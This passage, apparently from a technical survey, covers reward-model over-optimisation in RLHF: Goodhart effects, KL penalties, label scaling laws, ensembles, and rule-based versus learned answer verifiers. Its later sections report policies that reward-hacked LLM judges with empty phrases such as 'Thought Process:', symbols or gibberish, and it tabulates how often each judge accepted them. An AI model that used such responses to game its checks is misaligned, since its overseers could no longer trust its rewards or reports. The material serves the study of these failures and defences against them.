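| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

Any number of samples from 16 to 100 gives at least 96% of the largest possible gain, so a team loses very little by stopping slightly early or late. The large losses come from taking ten or a hundred times too many samples.

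A team can estimate the peak from early measurements. Dividing the gain by $d$ gives the straight line $a - bd$, so two measurements are enough to estimate $a$ and $b$. If independent judges measure gains of 0.61 with 4 samples and 0.80 with 16, then $a$ is about 1 and $b$ about 0.3, and the predicted peak is at 43 samples. The estimate is sensitive to error. If the second measurement had been 0.75, the predicted peak would have been at 19 samples. Because the curve is flat near its peak, stopping at 19 would still have achieved about 98% of the maximum gain.

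For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and falls to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. In KL terms, the gain falls to zero at 4 times the KL at the peak for best-of-n and 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

A stopping point found with best-of-n doesn't carry over to PPO, or the reverse. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting policy already gives, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy at every step, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that answers improved and then got worse at much higher KL with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Comparing different methods by KL is therefore misleading,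 though KL is still useful for comparing runs of the same method.

### Bigger reward models, more data, bigger policies

As the proxy reward model grew, $b$ shrank smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, while $a$ stayed almost constant under reinforcement learning. A larger proxy therefore gave about the same early progress, but the decline came later and was gentler. In the best-of-n parabola, halving $b$ with $a$ fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there.

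More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect if more capable policies find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost identical. Only two sizes were tested, both small by current standards, so it would be unwise to rely on this result for today's models.

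The formula also gives a reason to refresh the labels during training. If a team splits the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by $b\,d\log k$. With the same $a$ and $b$ and a distance of 10, the predicted gain is 3.1 with one reward model and 6.4 with three in succession. Gao and colleagues derived this increase but did not test it, and they assumed that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up.

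### Noise and extrapolation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen to a reward model.

The simplest, regressional Goodhart, involves only random noise. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. An answer with a very high proxy score probably has both a good $X$ and a lucky $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

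$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If both means are zero and both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and an answer that scores 4 is worth 2. If the noise variance is 3 instead, those answers are worth 0.5 and 1. The proxy exaggerates the gain more as the noise grows, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind can't by itself make the gold reward fall.

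The gold reward can fall only if the error changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which the policy reaches answers unlike any the reward model learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model would learn to reward length, even where extra words no longer help. The researchers had seen policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

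They suggest that noise mostly lowers $a$, and that failures on unfamiliar answers mostly produce $b$. That would explain why larger reward models, which should generalise better, have a smaller $b$, and why fresh labels help with $b$ but not with $a$. They did not measure either kind of error directly, so this remains an interpretation.

A policy can also deliberately manipulate its reward model, which is called adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas may break down for stronger models.

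### KL penalties and KL budgets

A team can limit the distance by stopping early or by subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the KL divergence from the reward, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that in theory a penalty and a fixed KL budget are two forms of the same problem, so every budget has a matching $\lambda$. The policy that solves it is

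$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $r$ the reward.

This formula shows why a weak penalty is dangerous. If the reward model overrates one of two equally good answers by 1 point, that answer becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to the other with $\lambda = 1$, and 148 times more likely with $\lambda = 0.2$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, in general, the gap between training on the proxy and training on the gold reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with $1/\lambda$.

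In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged, so a policy trained with the penalty was no better than an unpenalised one stopped at the same KL. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds, saving checkpoints and choosing among them afterwards is easier to get right, because the penalty has to be set before anyone knows where the gold reward peaks.

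A KL penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes, so a nat of KL that comes from padding is penalised no more than one that comes from correct reasoning. Current algorithms also use much more KL than their reward gains require. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL, while PPO and GRPO fell well short.

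### How far a set of labels can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The KL budget and the number of labels used to train the reward model both limit how much the policy can improve, so a large value of one is wasted if the other is small.

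The theory models answers as a large pool whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, which represents how well labels carry over from one prompt to another. The proof that no policy can exceed the limit has two parts.

The first half concerns the budget. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice is simply a draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality links averages under two distributions $P$ and $Q$: for any function $f$, the average of $f$ under $P$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under $Q$. Let $P$ describe the trained policy, $Q$ the starting policy, and $f$ a multiple $t$ of the reward's excess over $\mu$. The inequality then limits the gain $\Delta$:

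$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every positive $t$. The tightest limit comes from $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best the policy can do is find the best relevant answer among the $2M$, and about $2pM$ of them are relevant. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Allowing for the option of an unlabelled answer adds 1 to the count, and the limit becomes

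$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking. Choosing the top relevant answer from that ranking comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large. The same law holds when labels are noisy.

For the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from the labels and then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached and compared four formulas for its growth. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the share of variance explained was:

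| Gain grows with | Variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, both of which imply steeply diminishing returns. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies when labels were clean, and $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest when a third of the labels were flipped.

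When labels are the binding limit and $p = 1$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{11.5/9.2}$, or 1.12. At $2.50 a label, the extra 90,000 cost $225,000 and increase the gain by only about 12%. Extra labels help more when labels carry over poorly. With $p = 0.01$, the same purchase adds 22%. These percentages come from the theory because the experimental fits include a free constant.

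Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the KL budget near $\log(pM)$, which is 9.2 nats for $M = 10{,}000$ comparisons and $p = 1$. But nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and $p = 1$ is optimistic. Cobbe and colleagues trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions, for which the rule would give a budget of 13.5 nats with $p = 1$, yet their verifier's accuracy peaked at 5.0 nats. Their labels were verdicts on single solutions instead of comparisons, so the theory applies only loosely, but the gap is large. The rule is safer as an upper limit than as a target. The law also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because it describes the most that any policy could gain from the labels. A real policy trained against a flawed proxy can do worse.

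### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one scores too highly may not get too high a score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random seed, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

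Suppose the five models score one answer 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another 0.6 each time. The means are 0.7 and 0.6, so the mean favours the first answer, but only because one model scored it 2.0. Both cautious rules choose the second answer. Taking the lowest score gives 0.3 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0.49 for the first, whose variance is 0.43, and 0.6 for the second, whose variance is zero.

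With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. Ensembles performed up to about 30% better than single reward models when labels were clean, and up to about 75% better when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These comparisons used the largest n, where single models were past their peak, so using a smaller n for the single models would have narrowed the gap. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) removed it. A single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably.

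Later tests were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to study what makes the reward models in an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

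Ensembles of reward models pretrained from different seeds did best. On summaries, best-of-n with the largest reward models beat the starting policy 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But pretraining several models is expensive, so most teams would have to use an ensemble with shared pretraining.

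No ensemble prevented the errors that all its members shared. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and lost their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect doubtful cases close to their training data, but that far from it all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

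Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the problem. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The figure may be somewhat too low, because another network supplied the standard of quality, and that network's own mistakes look like mistakes all the judges share.

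Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. Detecting such an error requires an outside measure of quality.

The ensemble gave a small benefit in their experiment. Five judges together picked a correct solution from 32 candidates on 10% of 120 mathematics problems, 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge on average. No cautious or weighted rule for combining the judges' scores clearly beat the plain mean, but the test had little power to separate the rules because the policy was tiny and solved only 3% of problems on a single attempt. Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between the rules. An ensemble seems worth using if the budget allows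 the extra scoring, but it doesn't replace a stopping rule.

### What a gold model can't show about people

In most of these results, a neural network judged the answers. A gold model can be wrong in ways that people aren't, as Gao and colleagues' riddle shows. When the proxy could choose from 30,000 samples, it picked a sentence that defined a pothole as a "structural vulnerability". The gold model scored this sentence 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given "A sponge". By the experiment's definition the pothole sentence was the better answer, though hardly anyone who knows the riddle would agree.

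The set-up covers the error between the labels and the reward model trained on them, but not the error between the labels and what people want. A labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right, and a policy can exploit that preference while the gold reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

The gold model may also make the same errors as the proxy, especially if both were built from similar models or data. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the same policies with two judges: one trained on the same preference data as the proxies, and Google's PaLM 2, which was not. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking. Experiments with closely related gold and proxy models may therefore place the peak too late.

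The choice of gold model can affect which reward model looks best. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges and a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while direct judges gave one immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but they usually did worse as a source of reward. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak.

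One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the policy peaked lower but finished higher, at 542. High accuracy on a fixed test set evidently doesn't show how long a reward model will stay reliable under optimisation.

People might rank the judges differently. The gold model was a direct judge trained by the same method as the direct proxies, so it may favor the same kinds of stories. A limited check with a different network was inconclusive. The gold model matched readers' votes on 79% of story pairs, but people wrote those stories. Raychev and colleagues note that this figure doesn't establish that the model agrees with people about the trained policy's stories.

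Cobbe and colleagues found over-optimisation when they graded answers against answer keys, so it isn't an artefact of using a network as the standard. No one has yet proved that human preferences follow the same curves, with peaks in the same places. Aouad and colleagues also list human preferences and policy training as untested, since they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy.

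A team that wants to find its own peak therefore has to show people answers from its own policy. With 400 comparisons between the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, the win rate is accurate to within about five percentage points. At $2.50 each, these comparisons cost $1,000, much less than the labels used to train the reward model.

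## Checking answers against a known solution: rules or a learned judge

It is much easier to tell whether training still helps when every problem has a known solution. The verifier only has to decide whether the policy's final answer means the same as the reference answer. A few lines of code can do that for a whole number or a multiple-choice letter. The comparison is harder when the policy writes 45° and the reference answer is π/4, or when two formulas list the same terms in a different order. A language model would accept many such answers that programs reject, but language models also accept answers that no program would, such as a single colon.

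### DeepSeek's case for rules

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two rule-based rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward goes to correct final answers, which the policy has to put in a box, and to code that passes a set of tests. The format reward goes to responses that put their reasoning between the required tags. With these rewards, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

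*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks. The researchers had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. These reasons are connected because a team mostly retrains a reward model when the policy starts writing answers that the model scores incorrectly. DeepSeek released the paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

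For requests without an answer key, DeepSeek did use two reward models. The first, for helpfulness, learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The second model learned to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, using 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

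The warning covers neural reward models in general. Checking a solution against a reference answer is much easier than judging it without one, so a model that is given the answer might also be harder to exploit. That depends on the model, and whether to use one also depends on how much a team loses by sticking to rules.

### What rules miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rules mark answers incorrectly. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets that other teams use for reinforcement learning, sampled two answers to each problem, and had GPT-4o mark all 8,000 against the reference answers. GPT-4o's marks agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa 0.93).

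Two numbers describe a checker. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, so false negatives lower it. On mathematics, all three of the rule-based checkers in the study had a precision of about 99% or more. Their recall on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter policy was lower:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average, maths | Science questions |
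|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify (Hugging Face) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The study's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, matches only the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers parse mathematical notation into expressions that a program can compare. Replacing the string matcher with a parser therefore removes about half of the false negatives without any neural network.

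Recall also fell as policies got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong policies solving hard problems that weaker ones can't, because the answers to those problems take more complicated forms. If they are right, recall falls during training as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of the roughly 250,000 problems in a public dataset four times, and collected 226,000 answers that a popular checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were right, and a manual check of 200 such verdicts found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, and it can be high even when recall is high. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the checker has a recall of 94%.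 If the checker rejects all 100 wrong answers, it also rejects 54 right ones, so 35% of its rejections are mistakes.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the policy's answer or the reference. Formatting, such as a missing space, was second, and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other, was third.

In GRPO, if the verifier rejects the only right answer in a group, the whole group provides no learning signal. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier rejected every answer for about 50% of prompts, while the language model verifiers did so for only 35%. For the roughly 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no reward.

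### A model behind the rule

A hybrid design checks every answer with a rule first. An answer that passes is almost always right, so it gets the reward without further checking. If the rule rejects an answer, a language model compares it with the reference and makes the final decision.

If 500 of 1,000 answers to DeepScaleR problems are right, a rule with 94% recall accepts 470 of the right answers and rejects the other 30, along with the 500 wrong ones. Huang and colleagues used an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, to recheck the answers the rule rejected. On rejected answers from this dataset, the model had 50% recall and 70% precision, so it would recover about 15 right answers and accept about 6 wrong ones. The combined recall is 97% and the precision 98.7%, close to the 96.8% and 98.6% they measured. A mediocre judge can therefore improve the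 whole system if the rule has already handled the easy cases.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks reached 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the hybrid. The hybrid added 25.7% to the training time of runs that took about three days on 32 H100 processors. Training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap.

Xu and colleagues got the cost down to 6%. Their verifier, TinyV, also has 1.5 billion parameters and also sees only rejected answers, but it outputs "True" or "False" without writing any reasoning first. It learned from 159,000 examples, half of them right answers and half wrong. A version that reasoned before answering was too slow to be practical. They trained two policies with Prime Verifier alone and with TinyV behind it:

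| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because rules have trouble marking the answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Those averages may be a little too low, because Prime Verifier marked these benchmarks and would have rejected some right answers too. But the training problems were known to produce false negatives under the rule, which favours TinyV.

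Training only on problems with easily checked answers avoids this difficulty but seems to lower performance. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math after training on such problems with the rule, compared with 58.6% after training on problems with harder-to-check answers with the same rule. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, which may account for some of the gap.

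### A more accurate verifier that made training worse

The next step is to fine-tune the model that rechecks answers the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues had their 1.5-billion-parameter model judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept the judgements that matched GPT-4o's, and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. On answers the rule had rejected, the model's average recall rose from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%.

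The policy trained with this verifier did well at first. Around step 450, the training reward suddenly jumped. To calculate an oracle reward for comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. This reward fell steeply towards the end of the run, and benchmark scores collapsed too. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier was accepting these as equivalent to the reference answer.

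The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1 the rewards separated at around step 400. On the science questions they separated after about 200 steps, and the gap reached about 0.2. The table gives the best checkpoint of each run, so it hides the collapse but still shows the damage:

| Model behind Math-Verify | DeepScaleR (six maths benchmarks) | Skywork-OR1 (six maths benchmarks) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
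|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, untrained | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

General-verifier, another team's fine-tuned model, also has 1.5 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning. It had the best recall of any model in the study and gave the best results on two of the three datasets. With the researchers' own fine-tuned verifier, the policy's science score ended up slightly below the 36.4 it had before training.

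To see which verifiers were vulnerable, Huang and colleagues took 471 DeepScaleR problems and submitted 13 kinds of meaningless or misleading answer to each verifier. The table shows how often three kinds passed, and whether the policy exploited the verifier in the main training run:

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading preamble | Reward hacking in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
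| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B, untrained | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | No |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | Not tried |

The probe is a poor predictor of which run will fail. The untrained model accepted more gibberish than its fine-tuned version and nearly as many empty symbols, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to do so.

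Chance may also have played a part, because the policy has to produce a meaningless answer at random before training can reinforce it. Even then, such an answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt only on problems where its pass rate exceeds the policy's chance of solving them. A symbol that passes 24% of the time earns more on a problem the policy solves 10% of the time, but less on one it solves 50% of the time.

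In the accuracy tests, the prompt for untrained judges contained only the two answers, while the prompt for fine-tuned judges also contained the question. The next experiments show that adding the question can greatly increase the number of false positives, so some of the fine-tuned judges' extra vulnerability may come from the prompt.

xVerify, which outputs its verdict directly, is the one discriminative verifier in the study. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for its resistance. A generative verifier writes reasoning before its verdict, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. And a model that has learned only to separate right from wrong should learn to ignore surface features, whereas one that has learned to write free text may pick up accidental associations between style and correctness.

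They supported this with a training run that used xVerify as a backup to the rule. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and AIME accuracy was 21.7% at step 550, against 20.4% for the best of the earlier DeepScaleR runs. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence for the explanations. The policy exploited only one of the three generative verifiers used in the same training on DeepScaleR, so a run without exploitation is not unusual. xVerify also had twice as many parameters as the others and different training data.

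The probe is better evidence, because a version of xVerify with 0.5 billion parameters resisted almost as well as the larger one, which rules out size as the cause but not training data. Testing the explanations properly would require training the same model twice on the same labels, once to answer directly and once to reason first.

### Two words and a colon

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. When the researchers gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:".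 The judge marked about 90% of its responses as correct.

They then tested a dozen judges with ten responses that contain no answer: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six phrases that might open a solution, some of them in other languages. Every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average rate over the ten responses on each dataset, and the highest rate for any single response on any dataset:

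| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 66.2% | 76.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 62.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 9.0% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 20.2% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 57.7% |
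| OpenAI o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 37.3% |
| general-verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

A policy can exploit a judge that accepts few of these responses on average, because in training it needs only one that works. General-verifier accepted fewer than 10% of these responses overall, but it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of AIME problems. Even GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used for their oracle check, accepted 14.6% on average, so an oracle can miss the hacking it is supposed to detect. All these judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

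Among Qwen2.5 judges, false positives varied unevenly with model size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the fewest, but its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was close to chance (kappa 0.10). False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Agreement was high at 7 billion (0.85) and peaked at 14 billion (0.92).

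Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model rejects any answer that looks different from the reference, while slightly larger ones wrongly accept answers that only vaguely resemble it. The largest models may solve the problem themselves and answer "yes" because their own solution matches the reference, without properly checking the response.

To test the last idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge could not solve the problem. The 72-billion-parameter judge's false positives fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, where a judge often needs the question to compare the answers, they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The effect of removing the question could also explain why the two studies conflict. Qwen2.5-72B accepted hardly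 any nonsense in the probe by Huang and colleagues, whose standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that medium-sized judges offer the best balance. But their evidence comes from a single model family, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters accepted 76.9% of empty responses.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. The overall rate of accepting empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. These results complicate the theory that written reasoning makes generative verifiers vulnerable. The standard prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so the 72-billion-parameter judge wrote no reasoning that an answer could steer, yet it still accepted two-thirds of the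 empty responses. A direct verdict evidently isn't enough by itself. In both studies, the models that resisted gave direct verdicts and had also been trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

Zhao and colleagues propose a repair that adds to that training. They started with 160,000 labelled answers that another team had used to train Multi-sub RM. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions to 20,000 of the questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically announces what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined data. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added examples.

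The smaller of the resulting models, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and agreed with people on real answers as closely as GPT-4o did (kappa 0.90). Multi-sub RM, trained without the truncated solutions, accepted only 1.1%, so most of the reduction came from ordinary training on labelled answers. The truncated solutions mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

All of these tests used fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run with the repaired judge, and a policy trained against it for thousands of steps may produce other responses that the judge wrongly accepts.

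### When the answers are formulas

For some problems, rules are so unreliable that a learned judge is worth the risk. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents the Principia Collection, a training set of 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, can fail on such answers for trivial reasons. In one case it failed because the reference was −4ni and the policy's answer was −4in, with the imaginary unit in a different typeface.

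To find out whether a language model would do better, the researchers sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and had two people mark each one. The annotators agreed on 168. Of these, o3 was right on 94.05% and Math-Verify on 5.95%. The two figures add up to 100% because the sample contains only disagreements, so neither is an overall accuracy rate.

The reported precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 answers in the sample and wrongly accepted 88. The researchers picked equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so these counts don't show how common each error is. But they do show that the near-perfect precision of rules on ordinary mathematics may not hold for formulas. A hybrid can't correct a wrongly accepted answer, because the model never sees answers that the rule has accepted.

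Aggarwal and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with three verifiers on two datasets. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and the policy started at 13.3:

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, but on Principia it determined whether training worked. The pattern was the same in Meta's *RLLM* experiments, where a judge had little advantage over a rule until the answers became hard to check.

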